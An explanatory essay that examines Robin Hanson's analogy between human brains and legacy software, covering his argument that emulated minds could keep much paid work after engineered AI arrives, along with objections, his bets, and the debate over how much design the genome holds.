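# The legacy-software analogy for the persistence of emulated minds after engineered AI arrives

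## Brain emulation, engineered AI and legacy software

The legacy-software analogy compares the human brain to a large, old computer program that an organisation keeps running because replacing it would be too expensive or risky. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years in AI research, uses it to argue that if people ever learn to run copies of human minds as software, those copies could keep doing a good part of the world's work long after better-designed artificial minds become possible. He calls the brain a "huge tangled legacy software system that no one understands well" in *Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?*.

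### Copying a mind without understanding it

A brain emulation, or "em" in Hanson's shorthand, is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. In the *Introduction* to his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes making one by scanning a brain to record the features and connections of its cells, then building a model that processes signals according to those features and connections. He judges success by behaviour. A good enough em responds to what it sees and hears much as the original person would, so one could talk with it and persuade it to take a job. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* uses an anatomical standard, counting a "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Hanson's standard is the relevant one for a question about employment, because employers pay for work.

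Hanson explains the idea by comparing it to moving a program from an old computer to a new one, most plainly in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*. One approach is to watch the old program, guess how it works, and write a new program based on that guess. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one so that the old program runs as it always did. Nobody has to know how the program works. People use emulators to play 1980s console games on laptops.

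For a mind, the old computer is brain tissue and the old program is everything the person knows and can do. The engineer can copy the program without understanding it but must understand the machine, just as the writer of a console emulator must know what each instruction of the console's processor does. In a brain, this means knowing how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson therefore lists three technologies that emulation needs: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and signal-processing models for every kind of brain cell. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum memo, neither the scanning nor the cell models are close to ready.

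Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Hanson often speaks of "porting" the brain's software, and Lee objects that porting means modifying a program for a new platform, which takes some understanding of the program. The right word is "emulation". But Lee argues that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both, and that natural systems are harder to emulate because nobody designed them. The difficulty is in the hardware, since a neuron has no equivalent of the finite list of instructions that somebody wrote down for a console's processor. When Horgan raised the same doubt, Hanson answered that explanation is not all or nothing. People already use engineered replacements for organs that exchange signals with the brain, and an em needs only a model of what each cell type does with signals, not a theory of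 why the whole arrangement thinks. Such models would suffice, but only experiment can show whether brain cells have a level of description simple enough to copy, as the legacy argument assumes.

If brain emulation succeeds, its users will own a functioning mind without an explanation of how it works.

### Engineered AI

Engineered AI, also called de novo AI, is AI that people design or train without copying a particular brain. It includes two quite different ways of getting a machine to do something.

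In a hand-written system, a programmer states the rules. A hand-written spam filter might block any message that contains a phrase on a list the programmer wrote. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or experience. For a learned spam filter, the programmer writes a learning procedure and supplies, say, a million messages that users have marked as spam or not. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the filter's labels match the users'. Nobody writes the rules, and often nobody can say what they are. The language models behind today's chatbots are learned systems.

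Hanson's description of engineered AI varies. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he takes the "usual" kind of AI to mean hand-coded algorithms, including statistical methods. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he says that statistical analysis of large datasets generates a few parts of artificial code. That was a fair description of most software when he wrote it, but it is a poor description of the leading AI systems now. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, he uses a broader category, software that we "write (or train)". The difference matters because a claim about how hard it is for programmers to rebuild old systems may not apply to a system that learns its abilities through training.

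### Legacy systems and their vocabulary

A legacy system is old software still in use because its owner judges replacing it to be costlier or riskier than keeping it. For example, an insurance company might run its policies on a program from 1985 whose programmers have retired. The program contains forty years of special cases that thousands of customers' policies depend on, and a mistake in moving them to a new program would mean paying people the wrong amounts. So the company keeps the old program and hires someone to maintain it, even though a modern one would be faster and easier to use.

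The company could build a new system from scratch to do what the old one does, which is called a rewrite. Or it could refactor the existing code, reorganising it without changing what it does, so that later changes are easier. Hanson notes that refactoring is expensive but often worth the money because it delays a complete rewrite.

The cost of either job depends heavily on modularity, the degree to which programmers can change parts of a system without changing the others. If the insurer's program is modular, a new layout for customer letters affects only the code that prints letters. If it is tangled, the premium calculation may read a date from the letter template, so the new layout produces wrong premiums. Each repair then requires further repairs elsewhere. Such a system usually becomes more fragile and harder to change as programmers adapt it year after year, a tendency they call software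 rot.

People and systems outside the program also come to depend on it. The accountants' spreadsheets are built around its peculiar policy numbers, the regulator's forms follow its categories, and the branch staff know its quirks. A design is entrenched when it has become hard to change because much else depends on it, and this can happen even to a program whose code is tidy.

Programmers write source code, which is readable text with meaningful names and explanatory comments. A program called a compiler translates this text into object code, the machine instructions that a processor carries out, and most of what helped a human reader is lost. Programmers who want to make a change therefore almost always edit the source and compile it again. A company that has lost its source code can still run the program, copy it, and move it to a new computer inside an emulator, but it can hardly alter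 the program. The owner of an em would be in much the same position, except that the em never had source code to lose. Hanson concludes that inspecting an em's circuits might teach AI designers rather little, since it is hard to learn programming by studying other people's tangled object code.

### The question

If cheap emulations already do most paid work when engineered AI becomes able to do it better, how long would emulations remain in use, and in what share of tasks?

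In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) describes a scenario in which ems first displace human workers. Engineered machines keep improving during the em era and may eventually become more capable than ems at almost every job, which could plausibly end the era. He thinks this second displacement is less certain than the first, because ems have more ways to improve than humans do.

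Measuring a share of tasks requires choosing how to weight them. Hanson illustrates this in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* with road surfaces. Gravel may cover a lot of roads by surface area, but asphalt strongly dominates by vehicle miles traveled. He weights the tasks that minds do by pay. His version of the forecast is a template for a bet that, within some number of economic doublings after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when more than some percentage of world income pays for em work. He leaves both numbers open, but adds that even 10% of world income soon after ems appear would keep his scenario "pretty relevant".

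The claim's strength depends on the percentage chosen. Old technologies seldom vanish; in one of Hanson's examples, people still walk in a world of cars and trains. It is therefore easy to believe, and not very interesting, that ems would keep some niche. The claim that they would keep half of all pay through many doublings, against competitors who do the same work better, is bold and needs a strong argument.

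The analogy also assumes that ems arrive before engineered AI, and that order now looks wrong. In 2016 Hanson expected the three emulation technologies within roughly a century and thought that engineered AI would need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs. AI has since advanced far faster than that. In a podcast from the same year, which Fox Business' *Why Our Crystal Balls Are Shrinking* (2016) transcribes, he said it would be a red flag if engineered AI reached human level first, because his scenario would then be less relevant. It would still have some relevance, since Hanson allows that computers may already hold many mental jobs when ems arrive, and expects cheap ems to take a large number of them back. But the spreadsheets, forms and habits would then have developed around engineered AI, which would have some of the advantage of being the old system.

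### The same hardware

Comparisons between people and computers today mix up differences in software with differences in hardware. The software in a human brain runs only on brain tissue, which isn't improving much, while other software runs on chips that have improved enormously for decades. A computer can replace a person in a job just because chips became cheap, even where the person's way of doing the job was better.

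Emulation would separate a human mind's software from its biological hardware. Hanson reasons that once this software can run on artificial hardware, its competition with engineered AI depends on which kind of software is more productive at which tasks. The whole legacy argument depends on this equal-hardware assumption, which rules out the objection that minds like ours must lose because neurons are slower than chips.

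The assumption that each competitor has access to the same hardware covers only the kind of machine it can use, not how much hardware it needs. Hanson concedes that an em has to run an entire brain even for a simple calculation, which makes ordinary software cheaper for small, simple jobs. Emulations could need very large amounts of hardware at first. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips of the H100 class, mainly because the state of all the synapses has to fit in memory. At that price no employer would hire one. The question above supposes that the cost has already fallen below a human wage, so it concerns a later period.

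Equal access also does not mean an equal fit. Programmers have spent decades matching conventional software to conventional chips, while human minds, as Hanson points out, already fit language, firms, law and government. He counts both kinds of fit as real advantages.

### Counting in doublings

Hanson measures how long something lasts by how many times the world economy doubles during that time. In his book, he gives rough doubling times for the past and guesses that an em economy would double about once a month because its owners could manufacture workers.

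| Economy | Time to double | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 150 years |
| Ems (Hanson's guess) | 1 month | 10 months |

Hanson counts seven to ten doublings in each of the three past eras, although the first lasted millions of years and the last a few centuries. He assumes each doubling brings roughly the same amount of change. In the Fox Business transcript, he says the hard part of forecasting is seeing through doublings, so a farmer could reasonably look ahead thousands of years but we cannot.

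Calendar time would make the forecast about ems sound trivial, because the economy would grow quickly and ems would run fast. If engineered AI displaced ems after ten months, an economy that doubled monthly would already have grown about a thousandfold (2 to the tenth power is 1,024), as much as in a whole past era. Hanson supposes that a typical em fits a career of a century or more into one doubling, so ten doublings would amount to at least ten centuries of em experience. Hanson's *A Post-Em-Era Hint* puts the entire era at a year or two of calendar time and millennia of em experience.

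A commenter on Hanson's post about cells argued that redoing the design work of the past should not be so expensive, because the next hundred years will contain more economic work than all of history before them. In a reply that is evidently his, Hanson doubted that a hundred years is a useful unit and preferred doublings of the economy. The objection still applies when time is measured in doublings. In an economy that has always grown at one steady rate, each doubling period produces as much as all earlier periods together. If a design stayed in use for ten doublings, the economy would produce about a thousand times everything it had made before in that time.

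The start of an em era would be an exception, and it favours Hanson. If growth switched cleanly from fifteen-year to one-month doublings, the first month would add very little to what the slower economy had produced over centuries. On those figures, the em economy would need seven or eight doublings to match all previous output. After ten, it would have produced between five and six times as much, which is far less than a thousandfold but still plenty of resources for a redesign.

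A doubling of an em economy may also involve less innovation than a doubling of today's economy. Today's economy grows mainly through innovation, whereas an em economy could grow by making more ems. Hanson calculates that if half of its growth came that way, it would double twice with the amount of innovation that now accompanies one doubling. Ems could then last through more doublings without facing more new ideas.

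The same conversion from years to doublings applies to the software he uses as evidence. At fifteen years per doubling, a program that has run since 1980 has lasted about three doublings. The first digital computers date from the 1940s, so software's whole history spans little more than five doublings, and no program can have survived the ten that would make up a full era.

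## The argument that emulations would last like old software

Hanson makes his argument in pieces, spread over several blog posts and the explanation of a bet, and he doesn't number its steps. The pieces fit together roughly like this:

1. Evolution searched for eons to arrive at the human brain, and each person then adds a lifetime of learning. A brain therefore holds the results of an enormous search for useful design.
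2. These results come as one integrated package, which nobody can split into smaller parts that work usefully alone.
3. Nobody understands the package well enough to rebuild it, or to change it more than modestly.
4. Finding something very different and much better would take a search of comparable size, which people may not be willing to fund.
5. Many other systems, including language, firms and law, already fit human minds.

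Hanson argues that once human minds can run on ordinary hardware, competitive users would keep reusing them, with modest changes, for a long time. He finds it plausible that these minds would often win out over other software, though he doesn't expect them to win every contest.

### Why brains are so integrated

Hanson's explanation starts from a shortage of space. A programmer who wants software to do something new looks for existing code that is close enough to edit. If there isn't any, she writes new code. Storage is cheap, so the new code can sit beside the old, and she tries to limit the links between them.

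Evolution could not start from scratch as a programmer can, because brain tissue takes up room and burns energy, and a brain's software cannot be stored apart from the tissue that runs it. Hanson says evolution could add an ability only by growing more tissue, deleting something old, or organising what was already there more efficiently. He thinks eons of reorganising produced tools that each serve many kinds of task. For example, some psychologists believe that people reason logically by picturing the situation. If so, the same tool may help people both find their way home and follow an argument.

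This makes the brain an unusual legacy system. The insurer's program from 1985 became tangled because programmers kept patching it without time to tidy it up, whereas on Hanson's account brains became tangled as evolution produced better ways to fit everything in. Both are hard to alter, but the insurer keeps a mediocre program because replacing it is risky, while an em's employer would be keeping a very good one.

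Hanson describes the abstractness of brain software differently in two posts. In his post about cells, he calls it less abstract than the software people write, meaning that it less often uses one general system in place of many similar ones. In his post comparing the two kinds of code, he calls it better abstracted. He says in both that it is more integrated and less modular, and the argument depends only on that claim.

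If a brain's functions were easy to separate, a firm could run only the parts that negotiate contracts and save the cost of running the rest. If they are too integrated to separate, the firm must either run the whole brain or use a different design. That integration would make what Hanson calls a "huge tangled legacy software system" both valuable and hard to improve.

The claim that nobody can rebuild a brain supports the argument less than it seems to. Nobody can build a horse even now, but cars replaced horses because a car only had to do the horse's job. For brains to stay in use, finding a different design that does the brain's job must also be very expensive. The argument depends mostly on this fourth premise.

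### The fit with everything else

The fifth premise appears most clearly in Hanson's explanation of a bet with Joshua Fox about which kind of artificial general intelligence will dominate first. Hanson gives bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes as examples of complex adapted systems. He argues that the more such a system has adjusted to the details of the systems around it, the less sense it makes to redesign it from scratch. The world economy has closely adjusted to the details of human minds, so a new kind of mind that inherits all those details should have a strong advantage over one whose designers must invent substitutes for them.

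In the post about cells, Hanson goes further and says that sets of mutually adapted systems can entrench themselves indefinitely if their environment changes only modestly, because a competitor has to replace the entire set. He contrasts systems that people design to work in many settings, such as hotel rooms and street grids, with systems that fit one setting closely, such as private homes and streets that grew up locally. Systems of the second kind usually do better in their own setting but are more at risk when it changes a lot.

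An economy that doubles every month seems like more than a modest change. Hanson could answer that the environment that matters to an em is mostly other ems, who would bring their language, firms and laws with them. That answer is fair for the start of an em era, but it gets weaker as engineered software takes over neighbouring jobs, since each job lost leaves the remaining ems with fewer colleagues whose habits match their own.

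### Cells in large animals

Hanson uses a comparison with biology to support his claim about the effort searching takes. Single cells lived alone for eons and evolved complicated internal machinery to do so. Different kinds of cells shared designs for their parts, which kept the designs fairly general. Cells in the human body still vary in volume by a factor of at least 100,000. Even so, it was apparently very hard to stretch the standard design into a single-celled creature that could compete with the large organisms we know. Large animals consist of many small cells instead.

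Hanson dwells on how wasteful this is. A liver cell lives inside a body that feeds and protects it, but it keeps most of the equipment that a lone cell needs in a hostile world. It has its own barrier, with control over what crosses it, and its own sensors for dangers and opportunities. It also makes nearly everything it uses, whereas a factory owner would look for savings by making things in bulk.

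Hanson argues that this waste has survived fierce competition among animals because the cell's thousands of parts fit each other extremely well. To produce an equally effective large organism on some other plan, evolution would have to start mostly from scratch, and might have to search nearly as long and hard as it did to find cells. A much better design may well exist, but evolution has not reached it in half a billion years of multicellular animals.

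In the comparison, human minds are the cells, and some larger future organisation of minds and software is the animal. An animal is mostly cells, but it also has parts that are not cells, such as bones and blood fluids, and conventional software could fill similar roles around the ems.

Hanson uses the comparison to answer people who think that minds which evolved for a vanished environment must obviously lose in a new one. By the same reasoning, cells that evolved to live alone should have lost when selection began to favour large bodies, but they didn't, so the reasoning is bad. The example shows that old designs can survive such a change. It doesn't show how often they do, because it is a single case and Hanson chose one in which the old design survived.

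### Objections to the cell comparison

Some readers doubted that cells were a relic. One commenter suggested that manufacturing at the molecular scale gains little from size and that having many cells provides useful redundancy. If so, animals kept small cells because they work well, and entrenchment does not explain why they persisted. Hanson, in what is evidently his reply, said that standard chemical engineering calculations suggest molecular manufacturing can benefit from scale. He did not give the calculations, although the comparison depends on them more than he acknowledged.

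Several commenters objected instead that evolution can only change a design in small steps, each of which has to be an improvement. It can get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change would improve even though a very different one would be far better. A human designer can see, or at least imagine, the better design and accept some years of worse results to reach it. One commenter added that disasters can make way for better designs by removing old ones, as in postwar Germany. One explanation of the country's economic miracle is that the Allies had destroyed its entrenched legal and economic systems along with its factories, which left room for more efficient ones.

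Hanson answered that every optimisation process has trouble with local maxima. Intelligence makes them easier to escape, but not easy. People manage plenty of entrenched systems today, and he expected entrenchment to continue even under superintelligence. He also pointed to a coordination problem, in which a single firm may do best by matching the standards everyone else uses, even if the world would be better off redoing the design together.

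Another commenter accepted that the most tangled parts of future systems might stay brain-like for some time, but asked how long. The commenter argued that specialised parts usually beat general ones, and that people can presumably specialise an AI system much further than they can train a human brain. Hanson replied that every known entrenched system, including cells, faces the same pressure to specialise, so he didn't see why it should matter more here. Cells support him up to a point, since evolution modified the standard cell to make nerve and muscle cells, which have very different shapes and jobs. But his reply leaves out half of the objection, because ems would compete from the beginning with a rival that is easier to specialise, and cells had no such rival.

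The commenter still found the reply convincing, but because of the comparison with software, not the one with cells. Part of the disagreement had been over the word "entrenched", which the commenter had taken to mean a long stretch of calendar time rather than of time as ems would experience it. The commenter seems right to prefer the software comparison. Intelligent people could have rewritten old software and decided not to, which is evidence of what designers do when they are free to start again. The history of cells makes the argument vivid but can't provide that evidence.

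The last complaint was that a modestly modified human mind might not be as loyal a component as a cell in a body, which gives up the interests of a free-living cell so completely that it kills itself when its neighbours signal it to. Other software has no such interests to give up, so it might make a better component. Hanson thought that modestly modified minds could still sacrifice a great deal, since people already put their own interests aside for the groups they belong to.

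### Which tasks brains would keep

Hanson asks which features of a mental task favour each kind of software, rather than expecting one kind to prevail in all mental work. The table summarises the tendencies he lists, all with other things equal.

| Feature of the task | Favours brains | Favours other software |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad problems that need many abilities at once | Small, simple problems |
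| Links to other tasks | Many, especially to tasks that brains already do | Few, so that the task is modular |
| Rate of change | Stable, long-lasting problems | Problems or contexts that change quickly |
| Level in an organisation | High, where decisions are slower and weigh wider effects | Low, where work is narrow and needs quick responses |
| Communication | Mostly within one mind | Fast and precise across a scope larger than one brain |

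The row on scope follows from the cost of running a whole brain for any job at all. Hanson observes that people have spent a century automating the tasks that simple, cheap machines could do. Those tasks will eventually run out. People will then have to choose, for each remaining task, whether to give it to some variation on a human mind or write a big pile of software to do it, possibly with the help of other software.

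Old software is usually inflexible, and by analogy this is a reason to avoid using brains in jobs that require adapting beyond the range they evolved for. Hanson believes that ordinary code rots faster than the older, evolved parts of a brain. Fast rot matters little where a changing problem would soon force people to write new code anyway, but it is a serious drawback in a job that stays the same for a long time.

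Hanson calls a task tangled when it is near the centre of the network that links each task to the others it must coordinate with. His examples are law, marketing, regulation, planning, management and governance. High-level tasks tend to be more tangled, but some low-level ones are too. Brains have an additional advantage in this part of the network because each kind of code coordinates more easily with its own kind. Recent investment in doing a task one way also gives that way an edge. The tasks that brains do should therefore form clumps that are hard for other kinds of code to enter.

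Hanson finds this somewhat reassuring, because if human-like minds keep the tangled jobs, very different minds may not often get tasks broad enough to be very dangerous. He also expects that the networks for conscious thought and mind-wandering, which are the most tangled, may change the least when people modify human-like minds.

Much of this rests on a comparison with the software of the time. Hanson wrote that the brain's generality was far beyond anything people could achieve with artificial code, however much hardware and labour they used, and he cited the large share of wages that human brains earn. Today's language models, which did not exist when he wrote, draft contracts, marketing copy and project plans, and nobody had to automate the simple jobs in those fields first. Generality therefore separates brains from other software less clearly than it did, although drafting a contract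 is only part of a lawyer's job and his prediction about whole jobs could still hold.

Hanson grants that artificial code may eventually become as well integrated as brain code. He adds that if ems come before then, the descendants of brain code may have become better organised too. That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the premise that nobody can change a brain more than modestly. There is less reason to call brain code a legacy system if it is easier to reorganise.

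### The 2017 polls

In August 2017, Hanson asked his Twitter followers two questions. On the 24th, he asked them to assume a distant future full of software and say which current kind most of it would resemble. On the 25th, he asked them to assume that all of it would resemble either the software in our brains or the software we write now, and say which would win where.

Most respondents expected whole new categories of software, quite unlike brains or familiar programs. But when choosing between brain-like and familiar software, only a quarter expected the brain-like kind to "lose big". Hanson found this surprising, given the reasons people usually give for expecting human-like software to lose: other software could lack human biases, scale better, remember more reliably, communicate over wider scopes, be easier to understand and modify, and rest more directly on formal theories of learning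 and decision.

Hanson argues that these reasons seem to apply just as well to familiar software. They don't support the expectation that some imagined new category will appear and beat the programs we have now, though people cite them for it. A new category would also start at a disadvantage, because nobody has yet invested in it or adapted other systems to it. He concludes that people are relying instead on a general belief that the space of possible software is huge and that competition will turn up something new. That belief is a reason to expect everything we know to change a lot, but not to expect human minds in particular to lose.

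The point holds better for some items on the list than for others. Large programs are often hard to understand, and few are based on a formal decision theory. But an ordinary database already has a reliable memory and no human biases, which are straightforward reasons for familiar software to beat a brain at some tasks.

The polls are weak evidence because they were informal, the respondents were people who follow Hanson, and someone who doesn't expect brains to "lose big" may still expect them to lose. The more useful result is that most respondents were betting on a kind of software that nobody had yet. Large trained models are arguably such a kind, and the enormous investment they have since attracted removes part of the disadvantage that Hanson described.

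### Asphalt and walking

Around 2019, about three years after his book appeared, Hanson returned to the question by comparing old and new technologies in general. Some new technologies largely replace older ones. Asphalt replaced gravel, air conditioning cools most buildings in rich, hot places, and Windows 10 displaced Windows 8. Others leave older ones in wide use. People invented cities ten thousand years ago, but only about half the population lives in them. We still walk even though we have cars, trains and planes, and builders use wood as well as steel.

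He proposes a rule to explain the difference. An old technology stays widely used when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies across settings. Variety within each technology also helps the old one last. For example, he imagines a contest between all technologies whose names start with A and all those whose names start with G. Each group is so varied, and used in so many settings, that neither could drive out the other.

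To illustrate the rule, suppose the advantage of engineered AI over ems varies across paid mental work along a bell curve, with each task weighted by its pay. If the average advantage equals one standard deviation, ems remain the better choice for about 16% of the work. At two standard deviations, they keep about 2%. For ems to keep 10%, the average advantage must stay below about 1.3 standard deviations. Variation among tasks therefore lets ems last longer, but how much longer depends on how quickly the average advantage grows, which the rule doesn't cover.

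Hanson expects the variety to be large because mental work covers an enormous range of settings, and people and computer systems both vary widely. He thinks the greatest danger to brains is a uniform advantage for computers. Today's computers have such an advantage in their hardware, but ems would remove it by running on computer hardware too.

The other possible source of a uniform advantage is a single breakthrough. Hanson notes that technologies that displace all their rivals more often come from one or a few key innovations than from many small ones. If one team found the key insight behind general intelligence, its system could displace people, or ems, at almost everything. Hanson calls this scenario "crazy" because progress in computer science has not come in such large jumps. But a uniform advantage doesn't require a single team. Many competing companies now build their systems by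 the same broad method, and an improvement in that method can help with law, programming and marketing at the same time. The advantage therefore varies less between tasks than it would if engineers had to build a separate tool for each.

Windows 10 beating Windows 8 fits Hanson's claim that old software lasts better than it first seems to, because a new version of Windows reuses much of the old one's code. Physical work is a more troublesome example. Hanson offers it as a case of slow and steady displacement, since machines have been taking over such work for a long time and people still do many important tasks by hand. But a commenter on his post about cells had already used factories to argue the opposite, asking how many jobs there need a human body and not just a human mind. Much handwork survives because guiding the hand takes judgement that machines have lacked. The body, too, is an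 evolved, integrated and poorly understood package, yet machines took over most of its work as a source of power.

### What the 80 percent refers to

In the same discussion of technologies, Hanson put an 80% chance on *The Age of Em* being a useful guide to the future. This estimate goes with his template for a bet on the share of world income that ems will earn, which also requires the book to be a useful guide to the period when they earn it. When a commenter asked about a deadline, Hanson said he had in mind fewer than ten doublings. The 80% is not the chance that ems will arrive before engineered AI, or that they will outlast it.

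Hanson calls the estimate unconditional, but the period in the template starts only once cheap ems exist. If they never do, it isn't clear whether he has lost the bet or it never began. The threshold for winning is also low. If the percentage were ten, Hanson could win even with engineered AI doing most of the world's paid work.

The 80% estimate and the book's 5% figure measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much Hanson changed his mind. The 80% is the probability that the book proves a useful guide, while the 5% is a share of future situations. In the book, Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 5% without that condition. He did become more confident, though. Asked what had happened in three years, he pointed to his theoretical arguments, including the account of brain integration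 he had posted that January, and not to any new evidence about brains or emulation.

Hanson's bets on which technology comes first test the same reasoning more directly. His bet with Fox will be settled when emulation-based minds and other artificial general intelligence together first control more computing power than biological humans do. Hanson wins if the emulation-based minds then control more than the other artificial general intelligence does. The bet is at even odds, and the loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in an S&P 500 fund has become by then. Hanson based his side mainly on the huge cost of creating complex adapted systems from scratch. He made a similar bet with Matthew Barnett, who asked the forecasting site Metaculus about it in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett on whether ems*. There, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

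If engineered AI arrived first, that would not settle how long ems would last if they came later, but it would count against the fourth premise, that finding a better design than the brain's should take a search on the scale of evolution's. Engineers would have reached general competence with a very different design in less than a century. Hanson's best defence would be that they did not search from scratch, because they trained their systems on text that people had already written.

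## Whether a brain is like a large old codebase

The first three premises of Hanson's argument are that today's brains are full of hard-won design, integrated, and poorly understood. The dispute over these premises is largely about how much of an adult's ability was already in the brain at birth.

### Likenesses and differences

Hanson attributes the tangle to evolution having little room for new code, so that it had to keep reworking old parts. Stanford's course notes *Introduction to Neuroscience* compare evolution to telephone companies, which still use copper wires because it is hard to cut off customers or abandon equipment that works.

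Evolution also never found several separations that programmers rely on. Hanson lists the separation of hardware from software, learning from doing, memory from processing, and memory addresses from content. The insurer's program keeps customers' records in one file and the rules for premiums in another, so a clerk can correct a record without changing the rules. A brain uses the same connections between neurons both to store what a person knows and to think. The table compares brains with old programs and with trained neural networks, such as those behind today's chatbots, on these and similar points.

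| Feature | Old program | Brain | Trained neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Separate | Same tissue | Separate |
| Memory and processing | Mostly separate | Mixed | Mixed |
| Learning and doing | Programmers edit, then users run | Both at once | Usually training first, then use |
| Source code | Exists, unless the owner lost it | Never existed | Exists for the training procedure only |
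| Documentation and tests | Often poor | None from the maker | Good for the procedure, poor for what it learned |

A brain resembles a trained neural network at least as much as it resembles an old program. Brains and trained networks both mix memory with processing, which makes them hard to edit. But a network that finished training last month is not a legacy system, so a system can be hard to edit for this reason without being old.

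The lack of documentation and tests is more typical of legacy systems. The owner of an em could copy it, alter the copy and give it a day's work, much as the insurer might try a change on a spare copy of its program. But that would reveal only severe damage, and a slight loss of judgement might not become apparent for years.

Brains also survive damage that would stop most programs. Hanson suggests redundancy may be part of the reason. Some people live independently and hold jobs without a cerebellum, which normally contains more than half of the brain's neurons. An employer might therefore leave out a large part of an em, which counts against a strict version of the second premise. This doesn't show that the cerebellum could do a useful job on its own.

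Parts of the brain have identifiable jobs. A small area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, responds to faces, and people who lose it have lasting trouble recognizing them. Hanson accepts that brains have identifiable parts but says dense connections run everywhere between them. A part with a known job may not be a module that engineers could change without disrupting the others, and evidence from injuries seldom shows whether it is.

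### Many tools or a few principles

A brain can be like a large codebase only if evolution's search found a lot. In *How Good 99% Brains?*, a 2016 post, Hanson distinguishes how many lines of code each part of a program has from how much computing power it uses. These can differ enormously. In a weather program, one short loop may use nearly all the computer's time, while thousands of lines for unusual cases hardly ever run.

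Hanson thinks brain volume measures resources, because activity is roughly similar throughout the brain. The regions researchers understand first are probably those with the least code. Someone who understood the easiest quarter of the brain by volume might therefore understand 1% of its code or less, and someone who understood 99% of the volume might still be far from building anything as useful as a brain. This is a good reason not to measure progress by volume, but it doesn't establish that the remaining 1% contains much code or that paid work depends on it.

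Hanson had already debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, online in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both exchanges. They mainly debated whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, which depends partly on whether a mind's power comes from its architecture or its content.

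Hanson compared a mind to New York City. A new city in the desert could have better roads and subways, but few people would move to it, because New York's value comes from the people already living there and the specific things they do. He thought minds were similarly powerful because they contain many facts, routines and strategies. When Yudkowsky pointed to his own head and spoke of "this algorithm", Hanson replied that it contained millions of algorithms.

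Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build a mind, and certainly not a thousand, but he admitted that this was an intuition from reading the field. His better argument was that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, yet do no science. He thought the five million years since the two lines split were too short for evolution to add much complex machinery, so he concluded that a small change in design must have made an enormous difference.

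Hanson answered that the change let people accumulate culture, and that culture is content. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view. *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of the 2011 debate, also cites the AI researcher Doug Lenat. Lenat concluded from his program Eurisko that AI's main obstacle was a lack of content, since a mind that knows more learns faster. Hanson conceded that Lenat's later system, Cyc, had plenty of content and still didn't learn fast.

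Language models have since shown that each side was partly right. They need vast content, as Hanson said, but a fairly short training program extracts it from data. "Content" in the debate covered both the tools that evolution built into everyone and what each person learns, and the legacy argument needs to distinguish the two.

### How much the genome can hold

Yudkowsky argued that the innate part must be small because the genome is small. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values, so it carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. He added that at least 90% of this is probably junk, and that the rest has to build the body as well as the brain.

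In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the information the genome can hold with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or 100 trillion in all. Identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10¹¹), so a complete list of connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023) puts the wiring at 4.6 petabytes, which would make the gap ten times larger.

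Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome has ample room to list every connection. A human genome can hold only rules for wiring. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

The genome therefore limits how much innate design a brain can contain, but the limit is high. If Yudkowsky is right about how much of the genome is junk, 75 megabytes remain, enough for a program of nearly two million lines at forty bytes a line. Yudkowsky remarked that the brain is not very complicated compared with Windows Vista, but nobody would want to rebuild Windows Vista from its object code. Hanson made a similar point in a 2016 mailing-list exchange, *sciam blog article*, writing that even 100 megabytes of tangled object code could take an awfully long time to figure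 out.

The innate part could be small and still include specific skills. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small artificial "genome" could carry one such skill. They trained a neural network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits. A smaller network served as the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the larger network, it output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network, fitted the small one to its connections, and used the small one's output as the large one's next starting point.

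A small network could generate the connections for one 322 times larger, and the large network then recognised 94% of digits correctly before any further training. It gets 10% with random connections and about 98% with full training. At 1,038-fold compression, the starting score was still 79%. On colour photographs, the starting score was 76% at 92-fold compression, compared with 89% after full training.

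A compact set of rules can therefore hold a particular ability as well as a general capacity to learn. But the compression in these tests fell far short of 600,000-fold, and recognising digits is an easy task. The compressed networks also learned no faster after their head start. When the researchers applied the digit network's rules to pictures of clothing, the resulting network learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections, so the innate skill did not help with this other task.

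A short description can still be hard to understand. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger says in an episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, that growing a brain takes very little information, but that nobody can predict the finished brain from that information without growing it. If he is right, the third premise could hold even if the genome's instructions for the brain were tiny.

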